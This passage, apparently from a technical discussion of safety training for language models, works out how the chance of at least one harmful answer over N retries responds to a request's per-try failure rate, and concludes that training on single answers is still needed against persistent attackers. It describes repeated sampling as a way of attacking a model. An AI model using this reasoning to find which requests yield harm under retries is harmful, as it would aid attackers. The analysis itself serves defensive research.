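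Training only against a very large number of retries would almost ignore the requests that fail most often, even though those requests cause the most harm when people ask only once. If a request has a chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries changes with $p$ at a rate of $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. With 64 tries, this rate is 34 for a request that fails 1% of the time and practically zero for one that fails half the time, because an attacker with 64 tries would succeed on the second request even after a modest improvement. A developer worried about persistent attackers would therefore still need to train on single answers.
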